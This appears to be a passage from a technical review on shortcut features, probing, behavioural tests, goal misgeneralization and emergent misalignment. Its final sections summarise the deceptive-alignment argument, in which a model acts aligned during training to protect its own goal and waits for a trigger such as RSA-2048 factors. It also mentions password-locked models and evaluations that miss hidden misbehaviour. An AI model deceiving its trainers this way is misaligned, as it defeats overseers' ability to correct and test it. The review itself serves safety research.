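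In both the grammar and photograph experiments, a simple rule fitted all the training data, but longer training helped with grammar and made features of the photographs slightly harder to read out from the network. Nobody has varied the networks, the data and the kind of feature one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them explains the difference. The safest course is to save checkpoints throughout a run and compare them on a test that separates the simple rule from the harder one, since the last checkpoint may not be the best.

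### Detecting grokking before it happens

A measurement that showed generalization was coming would spare developers from guessing how long to wait. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) proposes one based on the last layer before the output. It divides the average squared distance between the centres of different classes by the average squared distance of examples from the centre of their own class. This ratio rises as the network groups held-out examples by their correct answers. The method signals coming generalization when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

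On multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before held-out accuracy passed 95% in all eight seeds. The average lead was 950 steps, in runs that took 4,200 to 5,900. Two other signals were less useful. The total size of the weights fell below its threshold only after the network had generalized, and a running average of the gradient gave an alarm anywhere from 2,300 steps early to 6,500 steps late, depending on the seed.

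How far the alarm came ahead of generalization varied much more between tasks than between seeds. On a task of combining rearrangements of five items, the alarm came at step 5,400 and the network generalized at step 20,200. When the training set contained 40% of the multiplication pairs instead of 30%, the alarm came 500 steps after the network generalized. The alarm therefore gives little indication of how much longer a run needs.

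Golwala also tried the alarm as a stopping rule, ending each of five runs 200 steps after the alarm went off. This saved an average of 18.6% of the steps needed to reach 95% accuracy. But only one of the five networks had generalized by then, with an accuracy of 99.3%. The rule ended training too soon for the other four, which scored between 7.1% and 36.5%, so the alarm makes more sense as a reason to continue training.

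When Golwala cut the learning rate to a tenth at the alarm, two of three networks had not generalized by step 20,000, whereas all three generalized by step 6,400 without the cut. A decaying learning rate could presumably have the same effect if it became small just as the network was about to generalize.

Each measurement took at least as long as 25 training steps, which is a lot for such small networks. A more serious gap is that the networks in the main experiments did eventually generalize, so the results don't show how often the alarm would go off in a run that never generalizes. A developer would need that figure to decide whether to keep paying for more training.

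The ratio also depends on having held-out examples that show whether the network has learned the missing rule. In modular arithmetic, a network that has only memorized its training pairs cannot group the other pairs correctly. In the grammar tasks, a network that uses the simple rule already answers ordinary held-out sentences correctly, so its classes could be well separated long before it learns the hierarchical rule.

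## Features that are learned but not used

When a network's answers follow an easy feature, it may not have learned the harder feature, or it may have learned it but given it too little weight. Retraining only the last layer may be enough to correct the weighting, but a feature the network hasn't learned requires more training or different data.

A feature is decodable if a simple readout, trained on the network's internal activations, can recover it. The network uses the feature if changing it changes the output. Suppose a network has to tell triangles from trapezoids, and almost all the triangles in its training data are red and almost all the trapezoids orange. Its last hidden layer has two units. One gives c, which is +1 for red and −1 for orange, and the other gives s, which is +1 for a triangle and −1 for a trapezoid. The network answers "triangle" when this score is positive:

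f = 4c + s.

For an orange triangle, f is −4 + 1 = −3, so the network outputs "trapezoid". Colour decides the output for every red or orange shape, even though a readout that uses only s classifies all of them correctly. A grey triangle has c = 0, so its score is 1 and the output is correct. Shape therefore affects the score, but never enough to outweigh colour. If the score were 4c, shape would be decodable but unused. If the second unit didn't exist, shape would be absent from this layer.

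The two-weight example described earlier passes through a similar state. Suppose the easy feature is right 99% of the time and its weight stays at the best value given the harder feature's current weight. Partway through training, the easy feature's weight is about 3.7 and the harder feature's is about 1. The predictor gets the exceptions right only once the harder feature's weight exceeds about 2.6. If training ends before then, the predictor has partly learned the harder feature but still follows the easy one whenever they disagree.

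### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether real networks are in this state. One of their datasets was Waterbirds, where only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a landbird in front of water or a waterbird in front of land. Their method works like this:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way, then discard the last layer and freeze the others.
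2. Take held-out images and sort them into groups by bird and background. Drop images at random until all the groups are the same size, so that the background no longer helps to predict the bird.
3. Run these images through the frozen layers and record the activations that would enter the last layer.
4. Fit a new last layer to predict the label from these activations, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
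5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with ten random subsets and average the resulting weights.

The table gives accuracy on the group that each network handled worst, and on all groups weighted by their share of the training data.

| Dataset and task | Misleading feature | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
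| CelebA: blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: whether two sentences agree, conflict or neither | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments: toxic comment or not | Mentions of groups such as women or Muslims | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

These worst-group results were close to those of Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group. Average accuracy fell because the misleading features help on typical examples.

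Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that networks often learn core features even when their predictions rely on spurious ones. When they tested a Waterbirds network on birds with a plain grey background, its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The network's score for a whole image was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as in f = 4c + s.

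Blanking out the easy feature doesn't always show whether a network has learned the harder one. In images that pair a digit with a harder picture, a blank space resembles a 1 more than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels. The network may therefore still base its answer on the blank half.

Retraining the last layer does not always remove the preference for an easy feature. When shape and texture conflicted, a standard photograph classifier went by shape in 21.4% of cases. Fitting a new last layer on images with altered textures raised that share to 34.0%, but training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

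### What the network knew before training

The Waterbirds network was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so it may have learned to recognize birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by fitting a new last layer to the pretrained network without training the other layers on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.7%, about four points below the 92.9% in the table. When they started from random weights, retraining the last layer reached only 53.9%. Waterbirds is therefore good evidence that a network can contain a feature it doesn't use, but weak evidence that training on biased data teaches that feature.

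The network learned more from training on CelebA. The pretrained network reached 73.1% before this training and 88.3% after it, and even a network trained from random weights reached 85.0%. But gender is a poor shortcut in CelebA. Women who are not blond make up 44% of the images and blond women 14%, so gender alone can't identify which women are blond. The network has to learn hair colour to classify them, so it is not surprising that a readout can find it.

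In a stricter test without pretraining, the researchers placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder image, as Shah and colleagues had done, and varied how often the top digit matched the label. The harder image was a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a readout recovered the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone.

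With a perfect match, the networks followed the digit completely and got 0% on the worst group. A readout still recovered the harder feature well in the first two tasks, but a control experiment shows that this alone is not evidence that the networks had learned it. The researchers trained other networks only on the 0s and 1s, then fitted readouts for the harder images. These reached 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks. The networks trained on coats or cars with a perfectly matching digit did no better than these controls, so there is no sign that they had learned the harder feature. For 7s and 9s, the readout reached 99%, so that network had learned something beyond what it would have learned from the 0s and 1s alone.

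There is therefore good evidence that networks learn core features when the training data contain some exceptions to the easy feature. When there are no exceptions, whether networks learn core features depends on the task, and a high readout score alone is not enough to show that they have.

### Easy features that suppress harder ones

As with the coloured shapes, training made a feature harder to decode in another of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, where each image showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. A linear readout from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. Training the network on one of the two letters made that letter easier to decode and the other harder, though the readout still identified the other letter more often than chance.

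In another version of the coloured shapes, one feature gave the label perfectly and a second agreed with it to varying degrees. The second feature's decodability generally stayed at or below its level in the untrained network, rising slightly above it only at a correlation of 0.9.

The bit-string experiments described earlier give the clearest case of a missing feature. A readout could reliably recover the harder feature, an XOR, only when the network was using it, and more powerful nonlinear readouts did little better. A readout could still recover single input bits with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept the XOR's inputs without combining them. Training a new last layer would not have helped much, because there was little of the XOR for it to reweight.

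At first sight these results conflict with those of Kirichenko and colleagues, but the experiments differ in several ways:

- **Whether the network needed the harder feature.** In the tests that Kirichenko and colleagues ran with a correlation of 95% or 99%, the exceptions rewarded the network for learning it. In Hermann and Lampinen's images, another feature already gave every label.
- **How reliable it was.** The core feature in the paired images was always right, while the XOR was right only 90% of the time.
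- **How many examples there were.** The bit-string networks trained on just 256 strings, so they may have memorized the exceptions.
- **Where training started.** Hermann and Lampinen used random weights, while the networks in the table above were pretrained.

Kirichenko and colleagues also see no contradiction. They accept that networks can suppress a useful feature in constructed tasks, but argue that this didn't happen in many of the harder practical cases they tested. Because the two sets of experiments differ in many ways, it's unclear which difference matters most.

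A general measure of similarity between networks' activations can also miss a harder feature that a network represents. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both the easy feature and the harder XOR feature, then compared its activations with those of other networks. Overall, its activations closely resembled those of a network trained with a perfectly predictive easy feature.

### Separate units for each feature

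In the example at the start of this section, one unit represents colour and another represents shape. Qiu and colleagues found a similar division in networks trained on parities and staircases. Late in training, some hidden units had their largest weights on the inputs of the spurious feature, and others had theirs on the inputs of the core feature. Almost all the units for the spurious feature kept that role, while the units for the core feature developed their role gradually. In image networks, where it is harder to tell which inputs belong to which feature, the researchers fitted a separate readout for each feature and found that very few units had large weights in both.

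This separation helps explain why retraining the last layer works. In balanced data, the spurious feature is right only half the time, so its best weight is zero. A new last layer can therefore ignore the spurious units without weakening the core ones. Qiu and colleagues confirmed that retraining sharply reduced the weights on spurious units relative to those on core units. Retraining helped most early in training, when the network had begun to represent the core feature but still relied on the spurious one.

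As the two-weight example suggested, the spurious feature could persist after the network had learned the core one. At high correlations, a readout could still recover the spurious feature after extended training, and the output weights on that feature stayed large, even with regularization. When the correlation was only about 0.6, the feature became harder to recover and its output weights shrank over time. Longer training can therefore help a network answer more of the exceptions correctly without removing the shortcut.

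Some methods for removing shortcuts assume that a network learns the spurious feature first and the core feature later. Just Train Twice, for example, trains one network briefly, treats its mistakes as likely exceptions to the shortcut, and then trains a second network with extra weight on those examples. This can work for parities, but in staircases the network learns both features at once, so its early mistakes include both exceptions and ordinary examples it hasn't learned yet.

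Qiu and colleagues measured how well such methods find the true exceptions by dividing the number of true exceptions a method picks by the number of examples that are picked, true exceptions, or both. If there are 100 true exceptions and a method picks 100 examples, 60 of them correctly, it scores 60/140, or 0.43. On staircases and a harder image task, the best score stayed below 0.5, and giving the chosen examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy.

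### When training makes the harder feature worse

A new last layer can't ignore an easy feature so cleanly if the network has mixed it with the harder one. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, show that the outcome then depends on which feature is noisier. In their model, the label equals a signal from the core feature plus noise with standard deviation η_core. During training, the spurious feature equals the label plus noise with standard deviation η_spu. The lowest training loss puts a share

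α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

of the weight on the core feature and the rest on the spurious one. If η_core is 0.1 and η_spu is 0.2, α is 0.8. If the two are swapped, it is 0.2.

Suppose the network stores this mixture in a single unit. A new last layer can only scale the unit up or down. Dividing it by α restores the core feature to full strength but gives the spurious feature a weight of (1 − α)/α, which is 0.25 in the first case and 4 in the second. The spurious feature is pure noise in the new data, so recovering the core feature in the second case would also add a lot of noise.

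Ye and colleagues prove that when the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one, the error after retraining the last layer eventually falls to at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the lowest possible error, where η_core and η_spu are the noise levels of the two features. If η_core is half of η_spu, this limit is 1.25 times the lowest possible error. When the core feature is noisier, the error can remain far above the minimum however long training continues. The proofs cover a two-layer linear network with unlimited data and relatively few hidden units, so they may not apply to networks that keep the features in separate units.

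Their experiments show a similar pattern in ordinary image networks. They took pretrained networks, added wrong labels, and compared readouts fitted before and after training. On pairs of digits and photographs, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 percentage points to a loss of 12. On Waterbirds, where the background is misleading in 5% of the training images, training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points when the bird labels were correct. It reduced that accuracy when 6% of the labels were wrong, and reduced it by 5.5 points when 10% were wrong.

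Wrong labels also hurt Just Train Twice, probably because a mislabelled image looks like an exception to the shortcut. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels wrong, a new last layer reached 78.6% accuracy on the worst group when fitted to a network trained with Just Train Twice, compared with 87.6% after ordinary training.

To remedy this, Ye and colleagues freeze some of the pretrained network's features and train the rest. Freezing a quarter of them gave 92.4% at the same noise level. Freezing all of them gave 93.1%, so in this case training on Waterbirds added nothing useful to the pretrained features.

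### When a readout finds what training did not teach

High readout accuracy doesn't prove that training taught the network a feature, because untrained networks preserve a lot of information about their inputs. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) gives an example from a network trained to design molecules. A readout recovered chemical properties almost as well from an untrained copy as from the trained network, and training improved the readout by at most 0.036. Only the trained network could produce useful molecules, so training had taught it something that the readouts did not detect.

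The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many features, of which only a few are active at once. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that several common measures of these features did not always distinguish trained models from ones with random weights.

A readout can also compute the feature itself. For example, a small nonlinear readout can compute the XOR of two bits perfectly, so attaching it to a network that only copied its input would make the XOR appear to be in the network.

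Linear readouts reduce this risk, but they can memorize. For example, a readout for parts of speech may memorize which words are nouns. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control task, which gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of readout to predict it. If the readout scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, most of its success could come from memorizing. The readout may also detect something correlated with the feature rather than the feature itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

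One way to check how much a readout learns from its own examples is to train the whole network from scratch on them. When Kirichenko and colleagues did this with the balanced Waterbirds images, they got a worst-group accuracy of 35.6%, compared with 93.1% when they trained only the last layer. The balanced images were too few to teach a network to recognize the birds, so the frozen layers must have supplied most of that ability. To show that a particular training run produced this ability, one also has to fit the same readout to the run's starting weights.

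### Testing whether the network uses a feature

To find out whether a network uses a decodable feature, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. One method, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* attributes to Elazar and colleagues, removes the direction that the readout found. If h is the list of activations and w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are

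h − (h·w)w.

In the triangle example, removing the shape direction lowers the score of a red triangle from 5 to 4, so the answer stays the same. Removing the colour direction makes every answer follow shape. The size of the score and the final answer can therefore give different impressions of how much a feature matters, so both are worth recording.

Removing a feature's direction from the activations may leave the output unchanged even if the network uses the feature, because the network may hold a second copy in another direction. If the output does change, the test still needs a control, such as removing a random direction, since any large change to the activations could disturb the output. Even elaborate causal methods need a comparison with untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a proof that existing methods for matching a network to a causal explanation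 can, in general, produce explanations for random networks.

### Readable but unused features in language models

Language models also hold information that their answers don't reflect. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared two ways of ranking possible answers to factual questions, one based on a model's internal activations and the other on what can be observed from outside, such as its outputs. Across three models, the internal method measured an average of 40% more factual knowledge. A method trained to read activations may learn some of that knowledge itself, so interpreting this gap also requires the kinds of control described above.

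*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested directly whether models use the information that readouts can extract from their activations. It used sparse autoencoders to split activations into features, then compared the features that most affected a readout with those that most affected the model's output. The two sets overlapped only weakly. Removing the shared features flipped the model's output much more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the readout. Removing the readout-only features changed the readout's result but not the model's behaviour.

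Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tracked the gap between what models learn and what they use in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight training checkpoints each. From step 1,000 onwards, a linear readout recovered the correct answers to simple tasks almost perfectly, ranking positive examples above negative ones with a score of at least 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. On the same measure, the largest model's own outputs rose from 0.52 to 0.91, passing 0.9 only at the final checkpoint, step 143,000.

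Xun then pushed the activations along the readout's direction to see whether the output would change accordingly. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was no larger than the typical effect of a random push of the same size. In the other five, the effect was larger, and it was harmful in four and helpful in one.

These results suggest that a language model can carry information long before it uses that information well in its output, but they don't show that the model had learned the relevant feature by step 1,000. The study included no earlier checkpoint, so an untrained model might have given similar readout scores. The intervention was also simple and applied at a single point in the network. The best direction for reading a feature may be the wrong one for changing it, and Xun notes that the null results don't rule out success with other methods. A smaller replication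 with OLMo-2 models found a similar but weaker effect.

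## What a test of behaviour shows about what was learned

Most people who evaluate a model see only its answers. They can tell which feature it uses only from inputs where the features predict different outputs, and an ordinary test set may contain few or no such inputs.

### Why an ordinary test can miss the difference

Take again a network that has to tell triangles from trapezoids, when almost all the triangles are red and almost all the trapezoids orange. Suppose colour and shape disagree in 1% of images, in the training data and the ordinary test data alike. A test set of 10,000 images then divides like this:

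| | Triangle | Trapezoid |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 4,950 images; both features predict "triangle" | 50 images; colour predicts "triangle", shape "trapezoid" |
| Orange | 50 images; colour predicts "trapezoid", shape "triangle" | 4,950 images; both features predict "trapezoid" |

On the 9,900 red triangles and orange trapezoids, a model that uses only colour gives the same answers as a model that uses only shape, so adding more of these images would not help show which feature a model uses. If the test had no red trapezoids or orange triangles, both models would score 100%.

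A separating test uses only the 100 images on which the features disagree.

| Model | All 10,000 images | The 100 images where the features disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only colour | 99% | 0% |
| Guesses when colour and shape disagree | 99.5% | 50% |
| Uses only shape | 100% | 100% |

The one-point gap on the ordinary test is easy to miss. A random sample of 100 ordinary images has a 37% chance of including none on which the two models disagree, and the colour model then gets a perfect score. Labelling errors also obscure the gap. If 1% of the test labels are wrong, the shape model scores 99% and the colour model 98%, so a developer who sees 98% can't tell which model it is without knowing the error rate.

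### How to build a separating test

1. Name an easy feature that the model might be using. Shah and colleagues give the example of telling white swans from bears, where colour is enough except for polar bears.
2. Collect or make inputs on which this feature predicts the wrong answer, and change as little else as possible.
3. Make a second set in the same way, but with the two features in agreement. If the model fails on these too, the inputs may simply be too unfamiliar.
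4. Calculate what a model that uses only the easy feature would score, including any answers it would get right by accident.

Step 2 can either randomize the easy feature or reverse it. If the two classes are equally common, randomizing colour gives the colour model a score of 50%, but a model that guesses at random on the new images would also score 50%. Reversing colour lowers the colour model's score to 0%, which random guessing would almost never produce on 100 images.

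### "It passed, so it learned the rule"

Concluding that a model learned a rule because it passed a test assumes that a model that had not learned the rule would have failed. This assumption is false for an ordinary test if an easy feature gives nearly all the same answers as the rule. A test designed to separate the rule from other features supports the assumption, but only for the features it separates. For example, a model that passes a test separating colour from shape might still be using only the width of each figure at the top. It is safe to conclude only that the model learned the rule or something that agrees with it on every input tested.

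Safety tests of language models face the same problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which attempts to remove harmful behaviour only hid it. The models passed the standard evaluations but misbehaved when the prompt contained certain cues. The evaluations did not include those cues, so they could not distinguish a repaired model from one that only appeared repaired.

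### "It failed, so this kind of model cannot learn it"

To conclude from a trained model's failure that its architecture cannot learn the task, we also need evidence that training was not stopped too early and did not get stuck for a reason that a different run would have avoided. In the grammar tests that Murty and colleagues repeated, the earlier failures came largely from early stopping. In the multiplication experiments, the same small architecture succeeded once the training method changed.

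A model can also fail because of its random seed, as some of the small Pythia models did when they never learned to continue a repeated sequence. Baherwani and colleagues found that the seed mattered in three further tasks, including working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Successful runs learned the tasks at different training steps, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. They also cite earlier work showing that, on many tasks, models of the same size split into those that solve the task reliably and those that fail completely.

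If every run fails, the number of runs limits what one can conclude. The table gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of success, assuming that seeds succeed independently and with the same probability.

| Runs, all of which failed | Chance of success could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |

A method that nearly always works can still fail in one run. Even ten failures are evidence only about runs with the same length, architecture and dataset. But a single success refutes the claim that a kind of model cannot learn a rule, provided that the test distinguishes that rule from easier ones.

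### "Fine-tuning did not bring out the ability, so the ability is absent"

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller dataset. Evaluators use it to look for abilities that a model has but does not show when asked. If the fine-tuned model still fails, this shows that it never had the ability only if this fine-tuning would have brought out the ability had it been there.

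Fine-tuning is a training run too, so it can also end too soon. The learning rate may be too low or the number of steps too small. The model may also lower its loss by learning an easy feature of the new examples, such as the format of the answers, without using the ability being tested. In reinforcement learning, a model that never happens to succeed gets no training signal, so a negative result is especially weak evidence that the ability is missing.

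A positive control tests whether the fine-tuning can reveal a hidden ability. The evaluator runs the same fine-tuning on a model known to have the ability but not to show it. One way to make such a control is to train a capable model to give wrong answers unless the prompt contains a password, and then fine-tune it on prompts without the password. If the ability returns in the control but not in the model under test, the negative result is evidence that the second model lacks it. If the ability doesn't return in the control either, the fine-tuning was too weak to reveal it. The control is useful only to the extent that it resembles the model under test, and an ability deliberately hidden behind a password may be much easier to recover than one that a model only partly learned.

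Domingues and colleagues use a positive control for a related purpose. Their benchmark measures whether fine-tuning a model on one subject makes it misbehave on others. Some of their training datasets directly teach one of the measured behaviours, and the paper reports the score for that behaviour separately. If direct training did not raise that score, low scores on the other behaviours would be weak evidence that misbehaviour had not spread.

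A positive result also needs a control, because fine-tuning may teach the ability instead of revealing it. Suppose fine-tuning on 500 examples raises a model's score from 5% to 80%. If the same fine-tuning raises the score of a very early checkpoint of that model to 78%, the 500 examples probably taught most of the ability.

### What to report

A behavioural test measures one set of weights. The next checkpoint, or a model trained by the same program from another seed, may behave differently. Averaging across seeds can hide these differences. If five seeds score 100% and five score 0%, the mean is 50%, although no seed scored near that.

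Someone who wants to make a claim about a training method, and not just about one saved model, should therefore report:

- the number of steps and training examples, and how the learning rate changed;
- the stopping rule, including the score it monitored and its patience;
- the result for each seed as well as the average;
- results at several checkpoints, including some from after the ordinary score stopped improving;
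- separate scores for inputs on which the features agree and disagree.

Developers can afford to train small models with several seeds, but rarely the largest ones. The Pythia models in the seed comparison had at most 410 million weights. When a developer can afford to train a model only once, the claim should be limited to saying that this checkpoint failed this test. Later checkpoints cost much less than a second run because they need only storage or some further training.

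### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning provides some of the clearest tests for separating rules that work equally well during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

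Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. To distinguish this from a loss of skill, Langosco and colleagues counted separately how often agents died or got stuck. They also calculated how often an agent would touch the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed it slightly less often than they would have if it were invisible, so they may not have ignored it completely.

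Every level ended in a tall wall, so the agents could have learned "go to the wall" rather than "go right". Further experiments favoured "go right", but they could not rule out every other goal that fits the same behaviour.

In another game, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time, preferring colour over shape. The training levels were equally consistent with both interpretations, so whether this preference is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted.

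Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) investigates how many such levels an agent needs. Suppose the best possible reward on every level is 1, and an agent with the wrong goal gets the full reward on ordinary levels and nothing on levels that separate this goal from the intended one. If 1% of levels are separating, its average reward is 0.99. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible reward could therefore produce this agent. The paper's first theorem generalizes this example by showing that an agent with the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal if the share of separating levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and its likelihood depends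 on which goal training finds first.

In experiments with three maze games, a simulated mouse searched for cheese or for chests to open. With standard training, it learned the right goal only when separating levels made up about 10% of the training levels in two of the games and about 1% in the third. Substantially longer training helped only slightly in the third game. The 2% that was enough for CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

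A more effective remedy was to choose training levels by regret, which is how far an agent's reward falls short of the best possible reward on that level. An agent that heads for the usual corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so replaying high-regret levels gives it more practice on those. In the game with cheese in a corner, all the regret-based methods worked with only 1% separating levels. With no separating levels, they worked only if they could also create some by editing levels, because replay can only repeat levels that have already occurred. In the game with chests, one version did worse than standard training because its estimates of the best possible reward were poor.

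### Why narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of harmful behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Domingues and colleagues describe the original case, in which a model fine-tuned only on insecure computer code suggested violence as a way to make money. The training examples fit two rules, "give harmful answers" and "write insecure code, but otherwise behave normally". Both rules produce insecure code on programming tasks, so telling them apart requires questions on other subjects.

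Turner, Soligo and colleagues studied why models tend to learn the broad rule rather than the narrow one. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. According to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) then showed that a model learns the broad rule much more easily than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability.

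The broad rule is then the easy feature, probably because the narrow rule also requires the model to behave differently depending on the subject. If every training example is about medicine, no example rewards the model for learning to do that. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the earlier sections, where networks rarely learned a harder feature that no training example required.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. No run behaved clearly better on other subjects while fitting the training data equally well. This is weak evidence that the narrow solution is hard to find, because they varied only the schedule and all the runs may have ended near the same minimum.

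The broad rule affects answers to some prompts more than others. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the original model's activations on test prompts with its average activations on the fine-tuning prompts. The closer a test prompt was to the fine-tuning data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. When the researchers presented the same fine-tuning content as code instead of advice, it caused about half as much misbehaviour on average.

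Researchers disagree about what changes inside the model. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets shared nearly the same direction of misalignment in their activations. Li and colleagues found similar directions for datasets in a similar format, with a similarity of 0.77 between medical and financial advice in one model (1 means identical). The similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, essentially none. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model fine-tuned on medical advice made it misbehave more.

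On the other hand, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking one small set of directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. The two results are compatible if fine-tuning depends on a few directions already in the model, and those directions differ with the kind of data.

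How researchers measure the effect also influences what they find. The original test had only eight questions. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general explains the increase in the other models. But they trained each model from a single seed, so it is unclear how much the results would vary across seeds.

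*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces most of an apparent recovery from misbehaviour to a difference in the length of the responses in the training data. The recovery had seemed to happen almost at once, after a few good examples. With the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### Whether training stops correcting a model's goals

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that training might stop correcting a model's goal once its behaviour scores well. Their argument concerns a model that plans, in the sense that it searches for actions that achieve some goal of its own. It runs roughly as follows:

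1. Several goals fit the training data. If pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else lights it, a model that wants the button pressed acts exactly like one that wants the lamp lit.
2. The model probably acquires an easier goal first. Gradient descent improves a model through small changes, which favours goals that need less supporting machinery.
3. The model comes to understand its training. If its goal extends into the future, and it expects training to end, it can protect that goal by acting as training requires.
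4. Its behaviour then no longer depends on its goal. Changing the goal would not improve the score, so training has little reason to change it.

They call the last step crystallization and the strategy in step 3 deceptive alignment. Their example of this strategy is a robot that is rewarded in training for reaching corner A but whose own goal is corner B. The robot makes two attempts during training and three afterwards. If it goes to B on the first attempt, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training attempts, it keeps its goal and can reach B in all three later attempts.

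The first two steps resemble the competition between easy and harder features, but the last step differs. A network that relies on colour gets the exceptions wrong, and those errors produce a gradient that can teach it shape. A deceptive model would get the exceptions right, so extra separating levels would not correct its goal as they did for the game-playing agents.

The online essay *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* makes a weaker claim that applies before any deception. It argues that if a model's goal agrees with the intended one in 99% of cases, improving the goal brings 99% less benefit, so correction will be slow. Similarly, in the two-weight example described earlier, an easy feature that is right 99% of the time leaves about 4% of the gradient for the harder one. A long enough run with fresh exceptions could still correct the goal.

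The main objection to crystallization is that some loss usually remains, so training keeps pushing the model to change. Hubinger and colleagues partly accept this. A model that sometimes pursues its own goal during training, or misjudges when it is safe to do so, makes mistakes that training can correct. Working out when to deceive also takes computation that an honest model could spend on the task. But they expect a more capable model to make fewer mistakes, and they point out that correcting a mistake might improve the model's planning instead of its goal.

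Whether the objection succeeds depends on where the remaining loss comes from. A language model's loss stays well above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly, and changing the model's goal would not reduce that part. But if deception makes the model even slightly less accurate, the gradient on the goal is not zero, and training could eventually correct it. The size of the remaining loss doesn't settle the question. That would require knowing how much the loss would fall if only the goal changed, which nobody can yet measure in a large model.

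In another objection, a reader commenting on the essay points out that a model does not start with long-term goals. To become deceptive, it would have to acquire one and understand its training before training had corrected its goal. If separating examples appeared early in training, they could prevent this. The essay's reply to a similar suggestion is that such examples reward a deceptive model as much as an aligned one, but this applies only if the model is already deceptive.

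Hubinger and colleagues describe their analysis as speculative. The coin and cheese experiments support its first two steps, since the agents learned easier goals that fitted the training levels. The experiments provide no evidence for the last two steps, because nothing suggests that the agents understood their training or planned around it.

If the last two steps did occur, a behavioural test might not reveal them. The two goals would produce different behaviour only on inputs that convince the model that training is over, and no tester can produce some of these inputs. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of the factorization of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. A model could wait to see the factors before changing its behaviour, and nobody who tests the model today can supply them.
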